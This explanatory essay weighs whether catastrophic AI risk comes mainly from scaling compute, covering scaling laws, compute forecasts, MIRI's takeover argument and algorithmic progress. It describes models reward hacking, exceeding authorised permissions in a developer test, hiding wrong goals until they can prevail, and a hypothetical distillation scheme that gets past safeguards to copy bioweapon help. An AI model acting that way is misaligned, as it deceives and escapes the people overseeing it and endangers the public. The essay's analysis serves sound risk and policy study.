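# Does catastrophic AI risk come mainly from scaling compute and capability, or from other routes?

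## What does it mean to say that AI risk comes from scaling?

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes harm on the scale of a major war or a deadly pandemic. Many AI researchers take it seriously, but they disagree about where it comes from. One common view, the scaling account, is that it comes from scaling, which means training AI systems with ever more computing power. Larger training runs produce more capable systems, and sufficiently capable systems could do enormous damage, either by acting against their developers' wishes or by helping someone who wants to do harm. Other people expect the danger to come from AI that does AI research, from a defect in how companies train their models, or from a cheap copy of a powerful model in the wrong hands. The disagreement affects policy because a government that accepts the scaling account will watch the largest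 training runs, and it may miss the danger if the account is wrong.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, defines catastrophic risk as the risk of widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or a severe disruption of the world's social and political order. Existential risks are the subset that threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential, as extinction would. A pandemic that killed ten million people would be catastrophic but almost certainly not existential. The broader category is fairer for comparing explanations, because some of the people who worry about copied models or careless institutions are not trying to explain extinction.

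### How developers build and run a model

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training means adjusting the weights to improve the outputs. The total amount of arithmetic this takes is called compute, and it is counted in FLOP (individual arithmetic operations).

Developers can work out the figure from their hardware. *Thomson* (2026), a technical paper on a family of language models, uses the formula

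C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L the number of seconds they ran, H their peak speed and U the fraction of that peak they reached on average. The total for one model in the paper is 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP. A single one of the chips involved, running at its peak of 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second, would need about six and a half years to do that much. The largest runs are far bigger. Our World in Data, using a database that the research organisation Epoch AI keeps, gives about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, which is some 2,000 times as much. That is the highest estimate for any model, though not necessarily the largest run, since about half of the notable models in the database have no figure and many of the gaps are recent leading models. Among the models with figures, training compute has grown roughly 4.3-fold a year since 2010.

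Most of a model's general knowledge comes from pretraining, in which it learns to predict a very large amount of text or other data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Researchers track its progress by the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the model assigns a probability p to what actually comes next, and the loss on that token is −ln p. The loss is 0.69 if the model gave the right token a probability of one half, and 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. The model's loss on a long text is the average over its tokens, which researchers also call log-perplexity. The test text has to be new to the model, because a model could score well on familiar text by memory alone. *Interpreting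 a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) uses the scores of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed set of held-out data from the company's own code.

A model that predicts the next line of a proof or a program well has to learn a good deal about mathematics and programming. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), who is OpenAI's chief scientist, takes the stronger view that the field's many other techniques mostly harness an intelligence that pretraining has already produced.

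Reinforcement learning (RL) comes later. The model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to high-scoring attempts. The score may come from people's preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Unlike pretraining, RL needs compute to generate the model's attempts, and grading them can take compute too. In the training of the *Thomson* models, 32 extra chips ran throughout each RL stage so that another language model could judge the answers. How much of the compute budget should go to RL is an open question. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the best share for RL in small test models rose with the budget, from about 20% for a model of 50 million weights to about 28% for one of 680 million. Commercial models are much larger, so the direction of the trend is more informative than the percentages.

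Inference is the use of a trained model to answer questions or carry out tasks. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before they answer. This takes more inference compute and often gives better results, so a developer can gain some extra capability without training the model again. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that in 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent about $4.1 billion on compute for training and research and about $2.7 billion on inference.

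Even the money for training and research mostly goes to work other than the final training run, which produces the finished model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put final runs at 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024, and at 22.6% and 12.3% for two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, over roughly the following year. The rest went to experiments, generating training data, and unreleased models. The shares of FLOP may differ from these shares of spending, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do.

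"Scaling" can refer to several quantities, though for some years its meaning was fairly clear. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes 2018 to 2023 as the era of pretraining, when OpenAI increased the amount of pretraining about a million-fold between GPT-1 and GPT-4. Companies then began to scale RL and inference as well. The usual statistics cover only part of this. The training figure in Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* includes pretraining and fine-tuning (further training on narrower material), but not the experiments beforehand or the inference afterwards. Someone who says that scaling drives AI risk might mean the size of one training run or a company's whole stock of chips, and evidence about one doesn't necessarily apply to the other.

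### From compute to capability, and from capability to catastrophe

Capability is what a system can do when it tries, while misalignment concerns what it tends to do. A misaligned system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. Misalignment can arise through reward hacking, where a model gets a high score in training in a way the designers did not want. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) retells a well-known case in which developers rewarded a program for points in a racing game, and it learned to circle endlessly collecting points instead of finishing the race.

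Misalignment can decrease as capability increases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model that faces a difficult or impossible task will go beyond what it has permission to do. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time when it ran without its usual safeguards. GPT-6 Astra, which is more capable, never did. This was one test of the developer's own design, so it is weak evidence about how the models behave elsewhere, but it does show that a more capable model need not behave worse.

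The scaling account depends on two links. More compute has to produce more capability, and more capability has to bring catastrophe closer.

People who argue that more compute makes models more capable rely largely on scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that give a model's loss from its size, data and compute. But they seldom attribute all progress to compute. According to a Brookings summary of his influential 2024 essay, the AI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that capability rises with the amount of data, the number of weights and the compute, but he also identified two other sources of progress. One is greater algorithmic efficiency, which lets developers reach the same level of performance with less compute. The other is what he called "unhobbling", which covers techniques such as chain of thought that let a model make fuller use of what it has already learned. How much progress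 comes from scaling is thus an open question even among people who expect scaling to continue.

Whether a capability leads to catastrophe depends on events outside the model. Chin treats a capability as a hazard, something that may or may not lead to harm. A model that knows a lot of biology can help with medical research or with a weapon, but a catastrophe happens only after a further event, such as somebody releasing a pathogen. Chin also allows for harm from incompetence, when a system fails at a job people wanted done. In those cases, more capability might well make things safer.

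With the links separated, the main accounts of where catastrophe would come from are easier to compare. There are six.

1. Scaling: more compute makes AI systems more capable, until they are capable enough for a catastrophe.
2. AI that improves AI: AI systems take over AI research and make better software at an accelerating pace, while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed (a "software intelligence explosion").
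3. A new kind of algorithm: somebody finds a way of learning so efficient that modest hardware is enough for dangerous capability.
4. Flawed training: the way developers train a model gives it aims nobody intended, and a model no more capable than its well-behaved peers acts on them.
5. Small or copied models: a cheap model, whether specialised or copied from a larger one, gives a small group the means to do mass harm.
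6. Society's use of AI: governments, companies and individuals hand over so many decisions that people gradually lose control, or some vital system breaks down, without any leap in what AI can do.

AI that improves AI and a new kind of algorithm would both bring high capability without much more compute. Neither is a fringe idea. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's filing to sell shares, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets self-improving AI as the core of Anthropic's business plan. In an early 2025 survey cited by Brookings, 76% of the 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up the approaches of the time was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. Models have improved enormously since then, so the survey is better evidence of how many researchers expected to need new algorithms than of whether they were right.

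In the accounts that point to flawed training, small or copied models, or society's use of AI, catastrophe does not require much more capability than the best models already have. Copied models are a slightly awkward fit, since the copy gains its abilities with very little compute. But those abilities already exist elsewhere, and copying changes who has them and at what price. The price matters a good deal. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Stewart (2026), in an earlier issue, notes that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any other transformative technology.

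The accounts can also combine. Scaling might produce the first system able to do AI research by itself, after which progress could continue without new chips. This is why the question is usually whether risk comes *mainly* from scaling, though "mainly" is imprecise.

### Three meanings of "mainly"

Somebody who says that catastrophic risk comes mainly from scaling could mean that a catastrophe couldn't happen without scaling. They could also mean that compute is the best predictor of how dangerous a model is or when danger will arrive, or that compute is the best thing to limit. People often mistake an argument for one of these claims for an argument for the others.

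A model trained with relatively little compute can still have a dangerous capability, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose a company spends 10^27 FLOP training a large model that could, among many other things, guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. The company keeps the weights secret and blocks most requests for such help. A small group then sends the model questions through thousands of accounts, gets enough answers past the safeguards, and trains a small, freely available model on them. Including its original pretraining, the small model has taken 10^24 FLOP to train, a thousandth of the large model's total. It is nearly as helpful as the large model for making the virus, and it runs on a few chips.

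The technique is real and is called distillation. A "student" model learns from the outputs of a more powerful "teacher". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude in a distillation campaign. Cost figures often leave out the student's pretraining, which can make distillation look cheaper than it is, so the invented case counts it. The dangerous skill in the case and how well it transfers to the student are assumptions.

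In one sense, scaling was a necessary cause of the harm in the invented case. Distillation needs a teacher model and cannot directly push the best models any further, so somebody had to make the large training run first. But electricity is also necessary for every AI catastrophe, so being necessary is not enough to make scaling the main source of risk. A more useful version of the claim is that no catastrophe will happen unless training compute grows well beyond its present level. In the invented case, that was true until the company finished its large model and false afterward. Two people could agree on every fact in the case and still disagree about whether scaling caused the harm, because one counts the run that has already happened and the other asks whether a catastrophe would still require more scaling.

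Training compute is a poor predictor of which model is dangerous. An inspector who ranked all existing models by compute would find the copy far down the list, among many harmless models of the same size. Testing what the copy can do, or knowing which model's answers it was trained on, would be far more informative. Compute might be better at predicting when dangerous models will appear. If copies tend to follow the leading models after a year or so, the size of today's largest runs is a rough guide to what will be cheap to build next year. Even this is hard to establish from past data, because compute, spending, algorithmic efficiency and the number of users have all risen together, so any of them would look like a good predictor.

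Whether compute is the best thing to limit depends on when the limit is imposed. A cap of 10^26 FLOP imposed before the large training run would have prevented the teacher model, and therefore the copy. Imposed afterwards, the same cap would not prevent the copy, which takes a hundredth of that compute. By then it would make more sense to restrict bulk access to the teacher model's answers, or to control the laboratory materials that a would-be attacker has to buy. Compute could also be the most practical thing to limit even if better algorithms had contributed just as much to the danger, because chips, unlike algorithms, are physical objects that inspectors can count. Some laws already use training compute as a threshold for this sort of reason.

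Others would rather limit something closer to capability. Pachocki's essay proposes loss as a shared measure for safety standards. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes one commentator who thinks loss is "directionally much better than just compute" for pacing AI development, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A limit on loss would apply to a developer who reached the same quality of prediction with a tenth of the FLOP. It would probably not apply to the copy in the back room, because that copy's small base model predicts text no better than any other model of its size.

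## Why would larger training runs lead to catastrophe?

According to the scaling account, companies could cause a catastrophe by continuing to do what has worked, without a sudden leap in capability, a scientific breakthrough or any intent to cause harm. Developers have found that more compute, divided sensibly between a larger model and more data, lowers a model's loss by an amount they can roughly estimate in advance. Models with lower loss have generally been more useful, so companies earn more from them and can pay for a larger run next time. If this process continues past the level of human experts, it will eventually produce systems that are better than people at science and strategy, and one with the wrong goals could take over.

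### How loss falls as training runs grow

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 language models, the largest with about 16 billion weights, and fitted the final losses to the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of tokens in its training data. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can be certain how a sentence will continue. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss added by its limited training data. A and B set the scale of these two terms, and the exponents α and β determine how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. Training cannot remove E, so researchers call the other two terms the reducible part of the loss.

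Compute enters through the approximation C = 6ND. A model does about two operations per weight to process a token, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. The team's main test model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which comes to about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, so the formula gives

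L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94

With 100 times the compute, a developer could make both the model and the data ten times larger:

L = 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 = 1.81

The reducible part falls by half, from 0.247 to 0.124. Halving it again would take another hundredfold increase in training compute. If compute keeps growing about 4.3-fold a year, each hundredfold increase takes a little over three years.

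A drop in loss from 1.94 to 1.81 means that the probability the model typically assigns to the correct next token rises from about 14% to about 16%. This small gain multiplies with each token, so across a 100-token passage the larger model assigns the actual text a probability about 200,000 times higher.

The example increases N and D equally because that is close to the best use of a fixed amount of compute. The loss is lowest when αA/N^α = βB/D^β, where a 1% increase in size would help as much as a 1% increase in data. The best model size therefore grows in proportion to C^(β/(α+β)). *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that α and β are nearly equal in practice, so the ratio of tokens to weights stays almost constant as compute grows. The usual rule of thumb is 20 tokens per weight.

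Developers had previously followed a 2020 scaling law by Kaplan and colleagues, under which a tenfold increase in compute should go toward a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as much data. A model called Gopher, with 280 billion weights and 300 billion training tokens, was typical of that period. Chinchilla used about the same compute as Gopher, but the formula gives it a lower loss, 1.94 against 1.99. It also did better on a wide range of tests, scoring more than seven percentage points higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. So even in the standard demonstration of scaling, some of the progress came from learning to use the same compute better. Developers also don't always want the lowest loss for their budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that they often train a small model on far more than 20 tokens per weight, because small models are cheaper to run.

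The exact constants turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early, and that rounding had made the published numbers worse. Their version is

L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

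With these constants, the loss in the worked example falls from 1.97 to 1.89, and the reducible part falls by 56% instead of 50%. The basic pattern is the same, but the higher value of E leaves less loss to reduce.

The larger model in the example is also more than 40 times the size of any model in the original fit. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula predicts less accurately as the gap in compute between the fitted and predicted models widens. The formula also assumes 14 trillion tokens of fresh text and unchanged training methods. OpenAI's loss data from 2026 show a recent acceleration that a law with fixed constants would not predict.

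### Why nobody can read abilities off the loss

A developer who correctly predicts a loss of 1.81 knows very little about what the new model will be able to do. Loss is an average over the test text, most of which has nothing to do with any particular skill. Suppose that predicting one token in ten thousand requires a certain kind of chemical reasoning. If the probability a model gives those tokens rises from 1% to 90%, the model has more or less acquired the skill, but its average loss falls by only 0.00045.

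Steady improvement on individual steps can also produce an abrupt change in how often a model finishes long tasks. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time, and can't correct its mistakes, will finish a 50-step task about once in 200 attempts. At 99% per step, it will finish about 60% of the time. Counting only finished tasks would make this improvement look like the sudden appearance of a new ability.

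Average loss also hides differences between subjects, so a model that predicts text better overall can be worse on a particular subject. Hoffmann and colleagues compared Chinchilla with Jurassic-1, a model with two and a half times as many weights, on many kinds of text. Chinchilla usually predicted better, but Jurassic-1 did better on mathematics problems and on chat logs from a software support channel.

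The formula also covers only pretraining. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures their abilities by time horizon, the time a human expert would need for the tasks a model can complete. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) describes time horizons growing faster from around 2024, when developers began to use much more inference compute. The scaling law has no term for inference compute. Forecasts that take recent trends into account can also go wrong quickly. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, Cotra (2026) reports that the software engineering forecasts she made on 14 January already felt "much too conservative" a month later.

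Broad trends have nonetheless been fairly regular, and Alexander thinks the scaling laws have mostly held. However, a catastrophe would depend on particular abilities, such as designing a pathogen or breaking into a power grid, and those are much harder to predict than average performance. A company can test for them once the model exists, but by then someone could steal the model, or the company could lose control of it.

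### The compute-based forecast of 2020

Predicting when AI would become powerful enough to transform the world seemed easier than predicting which abilities would come first. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, published the most influential attempt. Her framework treats compute as a key bottleneck to progress, according to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*. She estimated how much compute it would take to train a system that could do almost everything a remote worker can, and then how soon anyone could afford that much.

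Cotra estimated the amount of compute required by taking a weighted average of several guesses based on biology, or "biological anchors". Some started from the computing power of the human brain. The largest, at about 10^45 FLOP, was the total computation in all the animal brains in evolutionary history. She then projected growth in spending, falls in the price of compute and improvements in algorithms to estimate when developers would reach the required amount. Her median date was around 2050.

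That now looks far too late. Alexander finds that Cotra predicted the growth of spending and the falling price of compute quite well but badly underestimated algorithmic progress. She assumed algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 200%. Her estimate came mainly from one study of image recognition, in which the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 16 months. She slowed that rate because she expected progress on a much harder task to lag behind.

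Because of this one error, the forecast growth in effective compute, which is the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, was too low. Effective compute grew about 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold, which over six years compounds to 1.5-million-fold instead of 2,200-fold. When John Crox put the measured rates into a 2023 successor to Cotra's model, its estimate moved from 2043 to 2030.

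Her own revisions began much earlier. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median to about 2040, partly because she had decided that AI able to automate AI research would be enough to transform the world. She had fixed the size of the model by comparison with the brain and used a scaling law to work out how much data it would need. The Chinchilla result called for more data at a given size, so it pushed her forecast later even though it made training more efficient. In the discussion of the update, one reader objected that more efficient training ought to bring the date forward, which seems right unless the comparison with the brain is very reliable.

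People still disagree about how much credit the forecast deserves. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that estimating the compute needed for human-level AI was the hard part, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Alexander thinks the choice of anchor mattered less, since removing all but the most plausible one barely changes the result. Forecasters still use the general approach. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) expresses milestones in effective compute, although it estimates how much is enough from METR's time horizons instead of comparisons with brains. The episode supports the idea that capability follows effective compute, but the part of effective compute that Cotra missed requires no extra chips.

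### From superhuman capability to takeover

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on this question for two decades, gives one of the clearest arguments that extremely capable systems would be catastrophic if scaling produced them. Its 2025 essay *The Problem* concerns artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses humans in every capacity, including science and war. The argument has four steps.

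The argument begins with the claim that AI can surpass human ability. Within a year, AI went from never having won a match of the board game Go against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. Biology limited human intelligence in ways that don't apply to computers. For instance, a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, whereas a company can often give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. Go is a favourable example, since a program can play itself millions of times and every game has a clear winner. But the argument only requires that progress doesn't stop near the human level, and it is hard to see why it would.

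MIRI next claims that a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, meaning only that it would keep acting to bring about a particular long-term outcome, whether or not it had anything like human desires. Stockfish, a chess program, has no feelings about winning, but it adjusts to every obstacle an opponent puts in its way. Companies want AI that can complete long projects, which requires the same persistence. Being switched off or having its goal changed would hinder a system pursuing almost any goal, while more money, computing power or influence would usually help. This claim is plausible but less secure than the previous one, because a system could be persistent about its task and still accept an instruction to stop.

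MIRI then argues that the goals would probably be wrong. Developers reward certain behaviour rather than writing goals into a model, and they get whatever internal machinery happens to produce that behaviour, which may include a tendency towards reward hacking. MIRI compares this to evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants, but humans ended up with a taste for sugar and fat. That taste was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. Similarly, a model might learn a goal that matches its developers' wishes during training and departs from them later. A clever system with the wrong goal would have good reason to behave well until it could win, so testing would not necessarily reveal the problem.

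The final step in the argument is that a hostile superintelligence would defeat humanity. MIRI compares such a system, at a minimum, to a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than normal people and never sleep. In a week they would do almost 200 years' worth of thinking. They wouldn't make 200 years of progress, since experiments take time, and MIRI concedes that a car 100 times faster would not make a shopping trip 100 times faster. But they could plan their experiments carefully and prepare several attacks at once, and only one would have to succeed. Humans might also die simply because the system took the resources they depend on.

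MIRI's leaders put the chance of extinction at upwards of 90% if governments don't respond aggressively. For four successive steps to have a combined probability of 90%, each has to be about 97% likely on average, given the ones before it. That is a lot of confidence in claims about systems nobody has built. A commenter on *The problem* on the forum LessWrong suggested that just having three years to work on nearly human-level systems would make a takeover look about a third as likely. Still, a much smaller probability would be alarming, and a catastrophe that killed millions of people would not require a system that could defeat everyone.

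### Does the argument have any evidence behind it?

MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, made much the same case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The most direct attack on it that November came from Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They founded Mechanize, an AI company, so they have a commercial interest in the answer. All three had also worked on the re-estimate of the Chinchilla constants. They mainly dispute what would follow if scaling worked, rather than whether it works.

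Barnett and colleagues mainly object that Yudkowsky and Soares offer parables instead of evidence. The book's online appendix lists real cases of bad behaviour, such as a model that cheated on coding tasks and another that praised Hitler, as signs of "alien" drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that cheating and antisemitism are familiar human behaviours. They don't demand proof from an existing superintelligence, but they think a theory of how training shapes goals should make predictions about present models, because otherwise no observation before the catastrophe could count against it. They compare the reasoning to suspecting that a colleague who brings in cookies plans to poison the office. The cookies are consistent with that suspicion, but nobody should believe it without further reason.

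They also reject the analogy with evolution. Natural selection can only change an animal's genes, which contain none of what the animal learns during its life. Training adjusts every weight in the network directly. They argue that training is therefore more like raising a child, and that a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will very likely condemn it too.

Finally, Barnett and colleagues expect developers to make AI safer the way engineers made cars and planes safer, by building successive versions and fixing what goes wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares think this approach must fail with the first system able to kill everyone, because that system has to be safe on the first try. Barnett and colleagues answer that there is a wide range between a harmless system and an unstoppable one. Microsoft, for example, would be difficult to shut down but couldn't conquer the world.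 They argue that AI systems will pass through that range and that developers will learn from them as they do.

Critics of the essay have replied to each of these points. On the lack of evidence, S.K. points out in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* that no known model could survive independently or take over, so it shows little that none has tried. Commenters replying to Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum added that the goals don't have to be alien, because even a human with far more power than everyone else combined would be frightening.

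The lack of attempted takeovers is weak evidence, for the reason S.K. gives. But the charge of unfalsifiability is only partly fair, because some steps have consequences for existing models. MIRI predicts that AI systems will look more goal-directed as they get better at long tasks, which researchers can check. Nobody can safely test the last step, in which a system has a real opportunity to take over.

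On the comparison with evolution, one reader replied that developers can adjust every weight but don't know what each adjustment will do to a model's goals. They choose a simple measure of success and let an automatic procedure change the weights, and a rule that simple could easily fit into DNA. The reader is right that direct access to the weights gives developers much less control than it appears to, though they do choose the training data, which evolution never could.

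The case for gradual improvement is stronger. Barnett and colleagues cite the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-5 in following users' instructions, and GPT-6 Astra's better record than its predecessor at staying within its permissions also supports the case. MIRI replies that good behaviour under supervision is weak evidence of how a system would act if it could get away with bad behaviour, just as the way someone plays a board game is weak evidence of whether they would abuse real power. Developers can fix the faults they notice, so the disagreement is about whether they could notice the dangerous ones in time.

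### Where compute matters in the argument

Most of the argument for takeover would be just as strong if the superintelligence came from a clever algorithm on a small cluster of chips. The four steps differ in how much they depend on scale.

| Step | Role of larger training runs | What else it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| AI passes human level | One way to get there | Better algorithms, or AI that improves itself |
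| It pursues goals | Indirect: larger runs may make long tasks possible | What companies train it to do |
| The goals are wrong | Little direct role | Training methods, and whether people can judge the results |
| It prevails | None, once the capability exists | Its advantage over the defenders, and chips to run on |

The chips in the last row are for inference. MIRI's nation of fast-thinking scientists would need chips to run on, and a superintelligence with access to only a few machines would be less of a threat than one with a data centre. Limits on computing power could therefore matter even if training compute had little to do with how the system arose.

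Scale also affects how much warning people get. If capability comes mostly from training runs that grow about fourfold a year, each generation of models should be only moderately more capable than the last, and developers can study one before they build the next. Barnett and colleagues' optimism is most reasonable under these conditions. MIRI's fear that there will be only one critical try is more convincing if a new algorithm, or AI doing its own research, could turn a manageable system into an unstoppable one between rounds of tests.

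## How much of AI progress comes from more compute?

Training compute for leading AI models has grown roughly fourfold a year, and the models have improved greatly over the same period. But developers also redesigned their networks, filtered their training data more carefully, added reinforcement learning and let models reason for longer before answering. If most of the improvement came from these changes, slower growth in compute would slow AI progress less than the scaling account suggests, and dangerous capabilities could arrive earlier than compute projections indicate.

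### Converting improvements into compute

Researchers compare different kinds of progress by asking how much extra compute each one is worth. Suppose a developer trains one model on ordinary web text and another on carefully filtered text. The model with the filtered text reaches a certain exam score after 10^19 FLOP, and the other needs 2 × 10^19 FLOP to reach the same score. The compute-equivalent gain from filtering is

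G = C_old / C_new = (2 × 10^19) / 10^19 = 2

where C_old and C_new are the amounts of compute that the old and new methods need for the same performance.

A modest improvement in loss can correspond to a large gain. With the published Chinchilla constants, doubling compute lowers the reducible part of the loss by about 10%, and a hundredfold increase halves it. A method that lowered the reducible loss by 10% without extra compute would therefore have a gain of about 2, and one that halved it would have a gain of 100.

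Based on the figures in Alexander's retrospective on Cotra's forecast, more compute accounts for about 54% of the growth in effective compute, and better algorithms account for about 46%. Effective compute grew about 10.7-fold a year. Better algorithms, which in this sort of accounting include better data, contributed a factor of 3, and more compute contributed a factor of about 3.6. Because these factors multiply, the shares are calculated from their logarithms, which add.

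The calculation, however, treats algorithms as if finding them took no compute. Developers find them mostly by running experiments, and in Denain and Wu's figures, final training runs made up less than a quarter of research and development compute spending at each of the three companies. The calculation also assumes that an improvement worth a factor of 3 in a small model is worth the same in a large one.

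### Better data and better models

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han tested whether better model recipes or better training text contributed more to algorithmic progress. A recipe covers the network's design and the procedure for adjusting its weights. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe and a public collection of training text. They trained models on combinations of the two at several compute budgets, up to 10^19 FLOP, which let them see how a 2019 recipe would have done with 2025 text.

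Loss would have been an unfair measure here, because a model does better on test text that resembles its training data. Patel and Han instead used OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. They repeated runs with different random starting points because test scores are noisier than loss.

At the largest budget, six years of improvements in data produced a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0, compared with 3.7 from six years of improvements in model recipes. The two effects were mostly independent, since adding a fixed contribution for each explained 88% of the variation in test scores. Data accounts for about 65% of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale.

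The data had changed a lot. The 2019 collection, OpenWebText, had only about 9 billion tokens, from web pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. By 2025, public collections such as UltraFineWeb drew on the whole web, and their makers trained a separate model to predict which pages would help most.

Multiplying the two gains gives a factor of about 44 over six years, or 1.9 a year. Alexander's figures use 3 a year, and the lower rate would raise compute's share of progress from 54% to about 67%. However, 10^19 FLOP is roughly a hundred-millionth of the estimated compute for GPT-6 Astra, and Patel and Han doubt that their results carry over to models that large.

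Better data might matter less for the largest models. Junk text harms small models more because they have little capacity, while large models can absorb a good deal of it and still learn from the rest. Very strict filtering would also leave so little text that the developer would have to train on it dozens of times, which works worse than using a larger collection of lower average quality.

Better model recipes might matter more, because their main contribution was probably making large runs possible. As runs grow, the adjustments to the weights can explode or shrink to nothing, and chips can run out of memory. A technique that prevents these problems has almost no compute-equivalent gain at 10^19 FLOP, where they hardly arise, but a run at 10^26 FLOP might fail without it. Some of what researchers count as algorithmic progress therefore lets companies use more compute, and would have been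 of little value to anyone without the chips.

### Algorithms that pay off only at large scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found experimental evidence that some efficiency gains from algorithms depend on scale. They started from an earlier estimate that algorithms had made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They tested the important innovations of the period in small models and found that together these explained less than a tenfold gain. From other published work, they estimated that the innovations they hadn't tested would contribute less than another factor of ten. Combined, the two groups explained less than a 100-fold gain, which left a factor of at least 220 unexplained.

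They found most of the missing gain by training models at several scales. Before the transformer appeared in 2017, many language models were LSTMs, which process text one token at a time and carry forward a running summary. A transformer can draw directly on every earlier token. As the team increased compute, loss fell faster for transformers than for LSTMs, so the transformer's advantage grew. Many other innovations showed little of this effect. By extrapolating to larger models and adding estimates from the literature, the team could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to transformers.

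A small difference in how quickly loss falls is enough to produce this pattern. Suppose the reducible loss is k/C^a with an old method and k/C^b with a new one, where b is larger than a and C is compute in units that make the methods equal at C = 1. To match the new method, the old one needs compute of C^(b/a), so

G = C^(b/a − 1)

If b is 20% larger than a, the gain is a factor of 10 when C is 100,000 and a factor of 100 when C is 10 billion. An experimenter who never tested C far above 1 would conclude that the new method offered little benefit.

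This result makes it much harder to separate the contributions of compute and algorithms. If training runs had stayed at their 2012 size, the transformer would have been a modest improvement, so its success is partly due to growth in compute. The figure of 6,930 depends on extrapolation and comes mostly from a single change of architecture. The study also ends in 2023, and more recent improvements might behave differently. Even so, the result is a good reason to distrust any single figure for algorithmic progress that is given without the scale it applies to.

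### OpenAI's loss data

Public experiments are tiny compared with those at leading companies, so it was unusually informative when OpenAI published 13 models' losses on its own code in November 2026. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses mean that the typical probability for the correct next token was about 37% for GPT-3.5, 40% for GPT-4 and 47% for the third model.

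Progress was uneven. Cotra and Denain, with their colleague Tom Cunningham at METR, fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and about one year at the later rate. The ratio is uncertain, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend.

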